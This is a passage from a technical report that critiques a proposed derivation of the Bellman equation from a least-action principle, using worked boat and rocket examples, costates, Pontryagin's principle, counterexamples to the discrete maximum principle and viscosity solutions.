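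- *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) derives learning rules from stationary action only after adding dissipative forces, which act like friction. Without friction, a ball in a bowl rolls back and forth for ever, while training is supposed to settle.

The form "kinetic minus potential" is by itself weak evidence of a connection to mechanics, since almost any trade-off between effort and gain can be written that way. *Physics of Information Geometry* (2026) has an objective of this form and treats a penalty for changing a probability distribution as kinetic energy. It uses "least action" only to describe the mathematical structure of each step and makes no claim about underlying mechanics.

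Guo and Schölkopf also posit that reinforcement learning is the Legendre transform of parameter estimation with Adam or RMSprop, a similar method. They support this by comparing the reward-based Hamiltonian of reinforcement learning with their proposed Lagrangian for parameter estimation, without carrying out the transform. The ordinary transform would fail because this Lagrangian does not contain ℓ's rate of change over time. The momentum is then zero at every velocity, so it can't replace velocity as a variable. The version with a moving particle does have a Legendre transform, but it corresponds to an agent that chooses the velocity of the parameters and has one particular reward, while reinforcement learning allows any reward and any dynamics.

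Guo and Schölkopf predict that stochastic gradient descent, which follows the slope without Adam's rescaling, is inefficient because it doesn't satisfy their equation. Adam does usually train language models much better. But Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, found that gradient descent with momentum, which averages recent slopes, can perform about as well as Adam if each step uses a small batch of data and the settings are well tuned. According to *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), even plain gradient descent becomes competitive with very small batches. The prediction therefore holds at best for some batch sizes, and the proposed Lagrangian doesn't explain why batch size should matter.

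Guo and Schölkopf describe their proposals as postulates for others to test, and Guo asks for collaborators on experiments in slides from October 2025. Guo was still presenting the idea in July 2026, in an invited talk at a machine learning conference. The derivation of the Bellman equation needs a sum of rewards and a rule for the next state, and it works whether or not learning has a Lagrangian.

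### A stationary path of rewards

When the next state determines the action, we can find the stationary path directly. Suppose the next state is s + a, so the action is the difference between two successive states. Substituting this into the reward gives a function of the two states alone:

R(s, s′) = r(s, s′ − s)

For n steps with a final reward h, the total is

J = R(s₀, s₁) + R(s₁, s₂) + … + R(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) + h(sₙ)

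Now change one state sₖ slightly and keep the others fixed. Only two terms contain sₖ, one for the step that arrives there and one for the step that leaves. The total is therefore stationary when

∂R(sₖ₋₁, sₖ)/∂sₖ + ∂R(sₖ, sₖ₊₁)/∂sₖ = 0

for every state between the first and the last. For the last state, h replaces the term for the step that leaves:

∂R(sₙ₋₁, sₙ)/∂sₙ + h′(sₙ) = 0

The first of these conditions is the discrete Euler–Lagrange equation. It involves only three neighbouring states because J is a sum over single steps. If J also penalised the variance of the whole path, the condition at each state would involve every other state. *Structure-Preserving Gaussian Processes Via Discrete Euler-Lagrange Equations* (2026) uses the three-state form to learn an unknown Lagrangian from measured positions, taken three at a time.

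As an example, suppose a boat is 1 kilometre off course and has two steps in which to correct this. The state s is its distance from the course and the action a is the change in that distance. The reward is −(s² + a²), which penalises both being off course and steering hard, and the final reward is −s². Substituting a = s′ − s gives

J = −s₀² − (s₁ − s₀)² − s₁² − (s₂ − s₁)² − s₂²

Setting the slopes with respect to s₁ and s₂ to zero gives

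s₀ + s₂ = 3s₁
s₁ = 2s₂

With s₀ = 1, the states are 1, 0.4 and 0.2, and the actions are −0.6 and −0.2. The total reward is −1.6, which we can compare with some other plans:

| Plan | States | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary path | 1, 0.4, 0.2 | −1.6 |
| Halve the distance each time | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | −1.625 |
| Correct everything at once | 1, 0, 0 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 1, 1, 1 | −3 |

Moving the middle state by 0.1 lowers the total by 0.03, and moving it by 0.01 lowers the total by 0.0003. In this example, the stationary path is also the best one, because J is the negative of a sum of squares and curves downwards in every direction.

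The boat example also matches mechanics, except that the boat moves in steps, because the agent chooses the change in its state. Here L = −r = a² + s², which is the Lagrangian of a particle of mass 2 with potential energy −s². This potential is a hill with its top at s = 0. The boat's path resembles that of a ball rolling up the hill and slowing as it nears the top.

Economists call the discrete condition the Euler equation and use it to study saving. With a discount factor, the second term gets a factor of γ. Suppose a saver earns interest at a rate i and gets a reward u(c) from spending c in a year. The condition becomes

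u′(cₖ₋₁) = γ(1 + i) u′(cₖ)

The left side is the reward lost by spending one pound less this year, and the right side is the discounted reward gained by spending that pound, with interest, next year. If the two sides differed, the saver could increase the total discounted reward by moving some spending from one year to the other. When γ(1 + i) = 1 and each extra pound spent in a year adds less reward than the one before, the best plan is to spend the same amount every year.

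The substitution requires every nearby next state to be reachable by exactly one action. The rocket does not meet this requirement, because no choice of thrust can take it from a given position and velocity to more than a few of the nearby ones. We therefore have to keep the rule for the next state as a separate constraint and vary the states and actions together.

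## Deriving the Bellman equation with multipliers

Guo and Schölkopf cite Donald Kirk's 1970 textbook on optimal control for this derivation and, for continuous time, Lawrence Evans's 2010 textbook on partial differential equations. In a note to their summary table, they also cite Todorov's 2006 chapter *Optimal Control Theory*, which follows nearly the same steps but minimises costs instead of maximising rewards.

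The process starts in a known state s₀ and runs for n steps without randomness, so the rule sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, aₖ) gives each next state. The agent chooses the actions to maximise

J = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + h(sₙ)

where h is the final reward. We assume that r, f and h are smooth, and for now that each state and each action is a single number.

### A multiplier for each rule

Changing the first action changes s₁, which changes s₂, and so on, so the effect on J is spread over all the later rewards. Multipliers let us vary the states as if they were independent and deal with these knock-on effects one step at a time. For two steps, the Lagrange function is

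ℒ = r(s₀, a₀) + λ₁[f(s₀, a₀) − s₁] + r(s₁, a₁) + λ₂[f(s₁, a₁) − s₂] + h(s₂)

Each bracket measures how far a path departs from the rule for the next state. On a path that follows the rule, every bracket is zero and ℒ equals J for any multipliers, so we can choose the multipliers that make the calculation easiest.

The next step is to collect the terms that contain the same state. The control Hamiltonian combines the reward for a step with the next state, multiplied by its costate:

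H(s, a, λ) = r(s, a) + λf(s, a)

With this definition, the Lagrange function becomes

ℒ = H(s₀, a₀, λ₁) + [H(s₁, a₁, λ₂) − λ₁s₁] + [h(s₂) − λ₂s₂]

Now s₁ appears only in the first bracket and s₂ only in the second. A longer process has one more bracket of the first kind for each extra step. Setting the derivative of ℒ with respect to each multiplier, state and action to zero gives four conditions. The last column applies them to the boat, where f(s, a) = s + a, r(s, a) = −(s² + a²) and h(s) = −s².

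| What varies | Condition | For the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier λₖ₊₁ | sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, aₖ) | sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + aₖ |
| Final state sₙ | λₙ = h′(sₙ) | λ₂ = −2s₂ |
| Earlier state sₖ | λₖ = ∂r/∂s + λₖ₊₁ ∂f/∂s | λ₁ = −2s₁ + λ₂ |
| Action aₖ | ∂r/∂a + λₖ₊₁ ∂f/∂a = 0 | aₖ = ½λₖ₊₁ |

The first condition is the rule for the next state. The second sets the final costate equal to the rate at which the final reward changes with the final state, since nothing else depends on that state.

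The third condition is a backward recursion in which each costate follows from the one after it, just as each value in the machine problem followed from the values one step later. A small increase in sₖ changes the reward at step k at the rate ∂r/∂s. It also moves the next state at the rate ∂f/∂s, and each unit of that movement changes the later rewards by λₖ₊₁. The sum of these two effects is λₖ.

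The fourth condition balances immediate reward against later reward. If the boat's first action is −0.6, steering 0.01 harder towards the course lowers the immediate reward by about 0.012. The action is stationary only if this raises later reward by about the same amount, which requires λ₁ = −1.2.

To solve the conditions together, we have to deal with the fact that we know the state at the start and the formula for the costate at the end. For the boat, we can call the unknown final state c and work backwards:

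- The final costate is λ₂ = −2c, so a₁ = −c and s₁ = 2c.
- The recursion gives λ₁ = −4c − 2c = −6c, so a₀ = −3c and s₀ = 5c.

The boat starts at s₀ = 1, so c = 0.2. The states are 1, 0.4 and 0.2, the actions are −0.6 and −0.2, and the costates are λ₁ = −1.2 and λ₂ = −0.4. This is the same stationary path as before. Replacing each costate in the recursion with twice the action also gives the earlier condition s₀ + s₂ = 3s₁.

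### A rocket, and paths that are not optimal

Substitution was enough for the boat, but the rocket needs multipliers, with a separate costate for each part of its state. Suppose the rocket starts at rest and has three steps. At each step, its position x increases by its velocity v, and v increases by the thrust a. Each thrust reduces the total reward by a², and the final reward is 6x.

One more unit of position at any time adds 6 to the final reward, so the costate of position is always 6. The costate of velocity is 0 at the end, because there is no time left to move. It is 6 one step earlier and 12 two steps earlier, because a faster rocket gains position at every remaining step. The condition on the action sets each thrust to half the velocity costate that follows it, so the thrusts are 6, 3 and 0. The last thrust is 0 because it would change the velocity too late to affect the position.

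The costates are also useful on a path that isn't stationary. Todorov chooses the multipliers to satisfy the two costate conditions, which removes the effects of the states from the first-order change in ℒ. Only ∂H/∂a remains at each step, and it is the rate at which the total changes with that action, including the action's effects through later states.

For example, if the boat does nothing, its states are 1, 1 and 1 and its total reward is −3. The costates are λ₁ = −4 and λ₂ = −2. Since both actions are zero, these are also the slopes of the total with respect to a₀ and a₁, so the boat should steer towards the course, and harder at the first step. Changing each action by a tenth of its slope gives a₀ = −0.4 and a₁ = −0.2, which raises the total to −1.72. Recalculating the costates and repeating the change raises it to −1.616, close to the best total of −1.6.

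This procedure alternates between a forward pass that calculates the states and a backward pass that calculates the costates. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2024) shows that backpropagation, the usual method of calculating gradients in neural networks, gives the same costates. The backward pass and backpropagation both apply the chain rule from the last step to the first.

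### Costates are slopes of the value function

So far we have conditions on one path and no value function. Guo and Schölkopf make the connection at the final step, where the only remaining reward is h. So Vₙ(s) = h(s), and the final costate h′(sₙ) is the slope of Vₙ at the final state. They then suppose that every earlier costate is also a slope of the value function, and check this against the recursion. Along the path,

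Vₖ(sₖ) = r(sₖ, aₖ) + Vₖ₊₁(f(sₖ, aₖ))

Differentiating with respect to sₖ, with the action held fixed, gives

Vₖ′(sₖ) = ∂r/∂s + Vₖ₊₁′(sₖ₊₁) ∂f/∂s

This is the costate recursion with slopes in place of costates. The slopes and costates are equal at the final step, so they are equal at every step.

But Vₖ is the best obtainable total, and the best action usually depends on the state. For instance, the boat should steer harder when it is further off course. We therefore need a reason to hold the action fixed, and Guo and Schölkopf don't give one.

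The reason is the envelope theorem. Let W(s, a) be the total from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally, and let a*(s) be the best action. Then V(s) = W(s, a*(s)), and the chain rule gives

V′(s) = ∂W/∂s + (∂W/∂a) × (rate of change of a* with s)

At the best action, ∂W/∂a is zero, so the second term disappears however quickly the best action changes. The term also disappears when the best action is at a fixed limit, such as a rudder's maximum angle, and a small change in the state leaves it there, because the rate of change of a* is then zero.

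If we plot W against s for each action, the graph of V is the upper edge, or envelope, of all the curves, which gives the theorem its name. V touches each curve at the states where that curve's action is best, and has the same slope there.

Adjusting the actions matters little when we move the boat's starting point. The table compares keeping the actions −0.6 and −0.2 with choosing the best actions for the new start.

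| Start | Total with the same actions | Total with the best actions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 1.01 | −1.63230 | −1.63216 | 0.00014 |
| 1.1 | −1.950 | −1.936 | 0.014 |

Moving the start ten times as far makes the difference a hundred times as large. The difference is therefore second-order, and both totals have the same slope, −3.2, at a start of 1.

The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that isn't optimal. Suppose that, with one step left, the boat always corrects its whole error, so that a = −s. The value of this rule is −2s², which has a slope of −1.6 at s = 0.4. Holding the action fixed at −0.4 gives a slope of −0.8. The other −0.8 arises because, under this rule, the boat steers harder the further it is off course.

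Eberhard and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a costate as the slope of the value of a fixed sequence of actions. The recursion then holds on every path, optimal or not, because the actions do not depend on the state. On an optimal path, this slope equals the slope of V by the envelope theorem.

Contreras, Pellicer and Villena (2016), in *Dynamic optimization and its relation to classical and quantum constrained systems*, reach the same conclusion by letting the action depend on the state. The costate equation then gains an extra term, ∂H/∂a multiplied by the rate at which the action changes with the state. This term vanishes for a rule that satisfies the condition on the action, and they call such a rule "inert" because it leaves the equations unchanged.

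Because the costate equals the slope of the value function, it measures how much a small change in state changes the best remaining total. If a gust pushes the boat from 0.4 to 0.41 before its second step, that total falls by about 0.01 × 1.2 = 0.012. Todorov notes that the same quantity is called a Lagrange multiplier, a costate, the gradient of the value function, an influence function and, in mechanics, generalised momentum.

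All of this assumes that V has a gradient at the states visited. Vinter (1986) observed that mathematicians had proved the identity only under very restrictive conditions, and presented a version that uses a generalised gradient and covers a large class of nonsmooth problems.

### The Bellman equation

The remaining condition is the one on the action. Replacing λₖ₊₁ by the slope of Vₖ₊₁ turns it into

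∂r/∂a + Vₖ₊₁′(f(sₖ, aₖ)) ∂f/∂a = 0

By the chain rule, the left side is the derivative of r(sₖ, a) + Vₖ₊₁(f(sₖ, a)) with respect to a. So the action on a stationary path makes this sum stationary. Guo and Schölkopf write the condition as a maximum, which is stronger than a zero derivative, and combine it with the equation for V along the path to obtain

Vₖ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Vₖ₊₁(f(s, a)) ]

This is the Bellman optimality equation for a process with a fixed number of steps, no discounting and no randomness. For random transitions, the paper replaces Vₖ₊₁ with its expected value but doesn't show the derivation. It also omits the subscripts on V, which are needed when the number of steps is fixed.

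For the boat, we can solve this equation backwards from V₂(s) = −s². With one step left,

V₁(s) = maxₐ [ −s² − a² − (s + a)² ]

The best action is a = −½s, which halves the distance from the course, so V₁(s) = −s² − ¼s² − ¼s² = −1.5s². With two steps left,

V₀(s) = maxₐ [ −s² − a² − 1.5(s + a)² ]

The best action is a = −0.6s, which leaves the boat at 0.4s, so V₀(s) = −s² − 0.36s² − 0.24s² = −1.6s². Starting from 1, these rules give −0.6 and −0.2, the same actions we found with multipliers. We can also compare the slopes of the value functions with the costates. Extending the costate recursion one step back gives λ₀ = −2 − 1.2 = −3.2.

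| Step | Value function | Slope | State visited | Slope there | Costate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.6s² | −3.2s | 1 | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| 1 | −1.5s² | −3s | 0.4 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 2 | −s² | −2s | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The control Hamiltonian differs from the value. At step 0, H = −1.36 − 1.2 × 0.4 = −1.84, whereas the value is −1.6. The two differ because H replaces the value of the next state with λ times that state. At the state the boat reaches, this linear term has a different value from the value function but the same slope, which is all that the condition on the action depends on.

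### Continuous time

When the agent acts continuously for a time T, f(s, a) is the rate of change of the state, so ṡ = f(s, a). The total is the integral of r plus the final reward h. There is now a multiplier λ(t) for every moment, and the Lagrange function is

ℒ = h(s(T)) + ∫ [ r(s, a) + λ(f(s, a) − ṡ) ] dt = h(s(T)) + ∫ [ H(s, a, λ) − λṡ ] dt

To vary the state, we integrate the term λṡ by parts, as in the derivation of the Euler–Lagrange equation. The conditions are then

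ṡ = ∂H/∂λ
λ̇ = −∂H/∂s
a maximises H(s, a, λ) at each moment
λ(T) = h′(s(T))

These are Pontryagin's conditions. The first two have the same form as Hamilton's equations for a particle, with the costate as momentum. The last applies when the process may end in any state. If the final state is fixed, there is no condition on λ(T).

Small changes to the action show only that ∂H/∂a is zero. To prove that the action maximises H, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* replaces the optimal action a with another permitted action w for a very short time. The replacement is so brief that the path barely changes, even if w is very different from a. To first order, the total changes by the length of the replacement multiplied by H(s, w, λ) − H(s, a, λ). This change can't be positive if the original path was optimal, so no permitted action gives a larger H.

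The value function has its own equation in continuous time. Let V(s, t) be the best total obtainable from state s at time t. Over a short time dt, the agent earns r dt and the state moves by f dt, so

V(s, t) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) dt + V(s + f(s, a) dt, t + dt) ]

If V is smooth, the last term is approximately V(s, t) + (∂V/∂t) dt + (∂V/∂s) f dt. Subtracting V(s, t) from both sides and dividing by dt gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

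∂V/∂t + maxₐ [ r(s, a) + (∂V/∂s) f(s, a) ] = 0, with V(s, T) = h(s)

The bracket is the control Hamiltonian with the slope of V as the costate.

Suppose the boat can steer continuously, with ṡ = a and the same r and h. Then V(s, t) = −s² satisfies the equation at every time. Its slope is −2s, so the bracket is −s² − a² − 2sa. The bracket's maximum is zero, at a = −s, and ∂V/∂t is also zero. Starting from 1, the boat follows s = e⁻ᵗ with costate λ = −2e⁻ᵗ. Pontryagin's conditions also hold, since λ̇ = 2e⁻ᵗ and −∂H/∂s = 2s = 2e⁻ᵗ. The total is −1, compared with −1.6 for two discrete steps, mainly because the boat now gets closer to the course throughout each unit of time, not just at the end.

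### One path and all the others

The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation is a partial differential equation that covers every state at every time. The paths that satisfy Pontryagin's conditions are its characteristics, so we can solve it along each path separately, using ordinary differential equations.

Blumenthal and colleagues show this by following the slope of V along an optimal path. Let λ(t) be the slope ∂V/∂s at the state that the path has reached. It changes both because time passes and because the state moves:

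λ̇ = ∂²V/∂s∂t + (∂²V/∂s²) f

We can also differentiate the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation with respect to s. The best action changes with s as well, but the envelope theorem lets us ignore this, so

∂²V/∂s∂t + ∂H/∂s + (∂²V/∂s²) f = 0

where ∂H/∂s is the derivative with a and λ held fixed. Comparing the two equations gives λ̇ = −∂H/∂s, which is Pontryagin's condition on the costate.

The curvature ∂²V/∂s² has cancelled. Computing it would require the slope of V at neighbouring states, which lie on other paths. Because it cancels, the state and costate determine how both change, so we can follow a path without knowing V anywhere else.

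A family of such paths can recover the whole value function. In the two-step problem, the path ending at state c passes through 5c, 2c and c, with costates −16c, −6c and −2c. Changing c moves the path through every possible state, so the slope of V must be −3.2s at step 0, −3s at step 1 and −2s at step 2. V is zero when the boat is on course, so integrating the slopes from there gives −1.6s², −1.5s² and −s². In the continuous version, the paths are multiples of e⁻ᵗ, and integrating the slope −2s gives V = −s².

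The choice between calculating one path and calculating the whole value function depends partly on the number of variables in the state. A grid with 100 values for each of six variables has a trillion states, while Pontryagin's conditions for one path consist of 12 differential equations and the choice of action at each moment. Todorov notes that the amount of computation for one path grows only in proportion to the number of variables. But the path is optimal for only one starting state, so a boat that drifts off it needs a new calculation, while the value function gives the best action from wherever the boat ends up.

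## Where the derivation falls short

For the boat, the multiplier conditions and the Bellman equation give the same path because the total reward curves downwards in every direction. Guo and Schölkopf conclude more generally that a stationary path should satisfy the Bellman equation. But without that curvature, a stationary path can fail to satisfy it, even when nothing is random.

### Stationary actions that are not the best

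Suppose the boat has a rock directly ahead and makes one decision, a, which is how far to the right of the rock it steers. Negative values mean the left. The total reward is

−(a² − 1)² + 0.2a

Passing about one unit to either side is good, and the right is slightly better. The derivative is zero when a³ − a = 0.05, which has three solutions:

| Action | Result | Total | Compared with nearby actions |
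|---|---|---|---|
| 1.024 | Passes on the right | 0.20 | Best |
| −0.974 | Passes on the left | −0.20 | Best |
| −0.050 | Hits the rock | −1.0 | Worst |

With only one step and no final reward, the control Hamiltonian H equals the total reward. All three actions satisfy every multiplier condition, but only 1.024 satisfies the Bellman equation. An agent that starts at −0.5 and keeps making small improvements ends up at −0.974.

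Guo and Schölkopf exclude the two inferior actions by requiring the action to maximise H. According to their formula, the derivative of H is zero at a maximising action, which is true unless the action is at a limit. The derivation relies on the converse, that an action maximises H if the derivative is zero there, and the rock is a counterexample. When the decision also affects a later reward, even the best action may not maximise H.

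### Maximising the control Hamiltonian

An agent starts at 0 and chooses an action a between −1 and 1, which becomes the next state s. It earns a² for the action and a final reward of −2s², so its total reward is a² − 2a² = −a², and the best action is 0. The costate is the slope of −2s² at s = 0, which is 0, so the Hamiltonian is H = a².

| Action | Total | H with a costate of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
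| ±0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| ±1 | −1 | 1 |

The best action minimises H instead of maximising it, and no other action satisfies the rule either. If a = 1, the costate is −4, and a² − 4a is largest at a = −1. If a = −1, the costate is 4, and H is largest at a = 1. Someone who alternated between calculating the costate and maximising H would switch forever between the two worst actions.

The rule fails because H replaces the next state's value with a straight line that has the right slope but no curvature. Here the second derivative is 2 for the reward and −4 for the final reward, so the true total curves downwards while H curves upwards.

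The opposite error is also possible. If the reward is −a² and the final reward is 2s², the total is a² and the worst action is 0. The costate at that action is again 0, so H = −a², which is largest at 0, and the worst action therefore passes the test.

In continuous time, an optimal action does maximise H, because the brief change of action used in the proof moves the state so little that the curvature of V has no first-order effect. We can see the difference by splitting the single step of the first example into two half-steps, each of which earns ½a² and moves the state by ½a. The total is now

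½a₀² + ½a₁² − ½(a₀ + a₁)² = −a₀a₁

The best plan is to choose 1 and then −1, or the reverse, for a total reward of 1. By switching, the agent earns the high reward of the extreme actions and still ends at 0. The costate is therefore 0, and both actions maximise H.

*An approximate maximum principle for finite-difference control systems* (Mordukhovich) shows that the rule holds approximately as the time step shrinks. *Pontryagin Maximum Principle for finite dimensional nonlinear optimal control problems* (Bourdin and Trélat, 2013) treats processes in which time flows continuously at some moments and jumps at others. It shows that the optimal action maximises H where time flows, but it obtains only a weaker condition on small changes to the action where time jumps.

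### The discrete maximum principle in the 1960s

Chemical engineers made this mistake soon after Pontryagin's principle appeared. They wanted a version for plants built as a chain of units, where each unit is a step. The chemical engineer Roy Jackson recalls in *Studies in the Optimum Design, Control and Operation of Chemical Plant* that by 1964 there were many papers and a textbook on this "discrete maximum principle". At a seminar in London that year, Jackson argued that the principle was false. F. Horn, who was in the audience, devised a more conclusive counterexample, and the two published it in 1965.

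Their example minimises a cost, so the supposed rule is to minimise H. Leaving out a second decision, whose best value is zero, the first step costs 1 − 2θ − ½θ² and moves the state to 1 + θ. The second step costs the square of the state. The total is 2 + ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. The costate there is 2, so

H = (1 − 2θ − ½θ²) + 2(1 + θ) = 3 − ½θ²

This is at its maximum at θ = 0, when it should be at its minimum.

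Horn and Jackson traced the error to proofs that used first-order changes to decide whether a stationary point was a maximum or a minimum, although these changes are zero in both cases. They kept a weaker result, that the total is stationary exactly when H is stationary at every step. In a second letter, they showed that this result is only the chain rule in another notation and wrote that, "though useful", it was "of no mathematical interest whatever". Setting the derivatives of the Lagrange function to zero can establish no more than this stationarity result. They did not claim to be the first to see the problem, since L. I. Rozonoer had pointed it out in 1959.

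Hubert Halkin proved the stronger rule under a convexity requirement, first for systems linear in the state and then, in *A Maximum Principle of the Pontryagin Type* (1966), for other systems. Holtzman's *Convexity and the maximum principle for discrete systems* (1966) gives an example where the rule fails without Halkin's requirement, but also shows that a weaker requirement, directional convexity, is enough.

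Directional convexity requires that, for any two actions available in a state and any weights, some single action leads to the weighted average of their next states and earns at least the weighted average of their rewards. In the example with reward a², the actions −1 and 1, weighted equally, have an average next state of 0 and an average reward of 1. The only action that leads to 0 earns nothing, so the condition fails. The original boat satisfies the condition because the penalty for steering by the average of two amounts is never more than the average of their penalties.

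Directional convexity ensures that the optimal action a maximizes H. Suppose some action b gave a larger H. By directional convexity, there is an action whose next state is a small fraction ε of the way from a's next state to b's, and whose reward is at least 1 − ε times a's reward plus ε times b's. Because the next state changes only slightly, the slope of the later total determines its change to first order. Switching from a to this action would therefore raise the total by at least about ε times the difference in H, which is impossible if a is optimal.

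Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Maximum principle* lists another case, in which everything is linear in the state but not necessarily in the action. The later total is then also linear in the state, so H's linear approximation of it is exact. The rocket in the previous section is an example.

Even when the rule holds, it is only a necessary condition for optimality. For example, directional convexity holds when the next state is s + a, with a between −1 and 1, and the only reward is a final reward of s². From state 0, action 0 gives a costate of 0, so H is zero for every action and action 0 counts as a maximiser. But action 0 earns nothing, while actions −1 and 1 each earn 1.

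### A stationary path when no best path exists

The conditions also don't guarantee that there is a best path to find. An example from Cannarsa, Giorgieri and Tessitore (2009), in *Lecture Notes on Dynamic Optimization*, can be restated for a boat in continuous time that must start and finish on course, one unit of time apart. Its reward per unit of time is

−s² − (ṡ² − 1)²

The boat should stay on course while always moving sideways at speed 1. It can come close by zigzagging. With k equal zigzags, its total reward is −1/(12k²), or about −0.0008 for ten zigzags. More zigzags always improve the total, but no path reaches zero, because a boat that never leaves its course has no sideways speed.

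Staying still satisfies the Euler–Lagrange equation and has a total of −1. It fails Pontryagin's stronger condition, since a speed of 1 gives a larger H, but applying that condition doesn't produce a best path either. The *Lecture Note for Bounded Controls in Continuous-Time and Control of Several Variables* (2026) explains that proving a best path exists typically requires a separate argument, using properties such as convexity of the cost.

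### One path leaves the other states open

Even if a stationary path is the best one from its starting state, it provides little information about V away from the path. For the original two-step boat, the costate λ₁ = −1.2 gives the slope of V₁ at 0.4, the state the path visits, but adding 100 to V₁ would not change this slope. Guo and Schölkopf remove that ambiguity by also requiring V to equal the remaining total along the path, so V₁(0.4) = −0.24.

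Many functions still meet both requirements. One is the straight line

U₁(s) = 0.24 − 1.2s

With U₁ in place of V₁, the Bellman equation at step 0 and state 1 becomes

maxₐ [ −1 − a² + 0.24 − 1.2(1 + a) ] = −1.6

The maximum is at a = −0.6, so both the value and the action are correct. The equation also holds at step 1 and state 0.4. A check of every state on the path would therefore find nothing wrong, but U₁ is wrong at every other state:

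| State at step 1 | U₁ | Correct value, −1.5s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| 1 | −0.96 | −1.5 |

U₁ does not satisfy the Bellman equation, because the equation must hold at all states. At state 0, the best the boat can do is stay there and earn 0, not 0.24.

The previous section recovered V for the boat by calculating a family of paths, which worked because exactly one stationary path passed through each state. Cannarsa and colleagues prove that the continuous-time version of this method produces a smooth solution for as long as the paths stay separate, but in general they eventually cross. Two stationary paths through one state may have different totals, which the maximum in the Bellman equation compares but the conditions on each path do not.

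### Value functions with kinks

Where the best path switches from one family to another, V can have a kink. Suppose an agent has one step left, can move by at most 1 in either direction, and receives a final reward of |s|, its distance from 0. It should move away from 0, so

V(s) = |s| + 1

V has slope −1 to the left of 0, slope 1 to the right, and no slope at 0. An agent at 0 has two best paths, one in each direction, with costates of −1 and 1. Neither costate is the slope of V at 0, so the step that identifies costates with slopes fails there. The Bellman equation still holds at 0, since the largest value of |a| is 1.

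With the smooth final reward s², the value is (|s| + 1)², which also has a kink at 0, so the kink does not come from the corner in the final reward. Rockafellar (2024), in *Optimal Trajectories and the Neoclassical Calculus of Variations*, calls the differentiability of V "far-fetched" in optimal control.

Kinks cause more trouble in continuous time, because the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation contains the slope of V. Let the agent move at a speed of at most 1, with the same final reward |s|, and let τ be the time remaining. Then V = |s| + τ, and the equation is

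∂V/∂t + |∂V/∂s| = 0

V satisfies this wherever s is not 0, since −1 + 1 = 0. But we can't simply ignore the kinks, because false solutions would then pass too. One is

U = the larger of |s| + τ and 3τ − 3|s|

This function has the correct final value and satisfies the equation everywhere except at its kinks. With one unit of time left, it gives state 0 a value of 3, although the agent can't finish more than 1 away from there.

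Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced a way to exclude such functions in 1983, called viscosity solutions. At a kink, we apply the equation to smooth functions φ that touch the proposed solution there without crossing it. For a maximisation problem, the requirements are

∂φ/∂t + maxₐ [ r + (∂φ/∂s) f ] ≥ 0 if φ touches from above
∂φ/∂t + maxₐ [ r + (∂φ/∂s) f ] ≤ 0 if φ touches from below

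The false solution U has a peak at s = 0, and the function φ = 3τ touches it from above. The left side is then −3 + 0, which is negative, so U fails. V has a valley at s = 0, which no smooth function can touch from above. Any φ that touches it from below has a slope p between −1 and 1, so the left side, −1 + |p|, is never positive and V passes.

Crandall and Lions proved that solutions of this kind exist and are unique under certain conditions. Rockafellar points out that those conditions exclude some convex problems, for which he and Peter Wolenski developed a separate theory. When the costs are convex, the value function stays convex, and at a kink the equation holds for the slopes of lines that touch its graph there from below.

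### Finite states and actions

The Bellman equation holds in the machine problem, even though there are no derivatives to set to zero and no costates. The same is true of some of the best-known applications of reinforcement learning, including chess, which Guo and Schölkopf mention as one of its successes. Neither a chess position nor a move can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, so their derivation doesn't explain why the Bellman equation holds for chess.

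If the states vary continuously but there are only finitely many actions, we can still compare H across actions without differentiating. But directional convexity usually fails, because no action leads to a state between the next states of two others.

### Which implication holds

In smooth problems, the Bellman equation implies the path conditions. Suppose the functions Vₖ satisfy the Bellman equation at every state and are differentiable, and the best actions are not at the limits of their allowed range. Along an optimal path, define each costate as the slope of Vₖ at the state visited. The final costate is then h′(sₙ), maximizing over actions in the Bellman equation gives the condition on the action, and the envelope theorem gives the backward recursion.

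The converse requires a reason why the stationary path is the best one from every state. The Bellman equation doesn't depend on this. The argument for it at the start of the report assumed only that the total is a sum and that the current state determines what can happen next, so it applies to boats, kinks and machines.

A defender of Guo and Schölkopf can say that they offer the derivation only to illustrate their postulate. Their final equation is also correct, because it maximises the reward plus the actual value of the next state. The error is in the previous step, which maximises H. The derivation is exact for problems like the original boat, where the next state is linear in the state and action and the rewards are smooth and concave. Rockafellar gives the corresponding result in continuous time, that the path conditions are sufficient when all the costs are convex.

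These replies make the derivation valid as an example, but they don't justify the postulate it is meant to support, that learning searches for stationary paths. In the rock problem, the Bellman equation selects only one of the three stationary actions. An agent that solves the equation is searching for the best path, which is also stationary in smooth problems without active limits.

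## How a value function proves a path optimal

Setting derivatives to zero compares a path only with its close neighbours, so a better path may exist further away. The value function can rule this out because it takes every alternative path into account. To use it this way, we first need a proof of the Bellman equation that doesn't rely on stationary paths.

### The Bellman equation without derivatives

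Suppose again that the process has n steps and no randomness. Let Vₖ(s) be the largest total, including the final reward, that any sequence of actions can earn from state s at step k. Because the total is a sum, it splits after one step:

total from s = r(s, a) + total from f(s, a)

Fix the first action a and consider the later ones. They can't change r(s, a), so the best they can do is maximise the second term. What is possible from then on depends only on the state reached, so that maximum is Vₖ₊₁(f(s, a)). Only the first action remains to be chosen:

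Vₖ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Vₖ₊₁(f(s, a)) ]

If no best sequence exists, as for the zigzagging boat, a version with the least upper bound in place of the maximum still holds.

Maximising the remainder first also reduces computation. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million sequences to compare. If the process has two states, the Bellman equation reduces this to 80 sums, one for each combination of step, state and action.

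### Comparing one path with all the others

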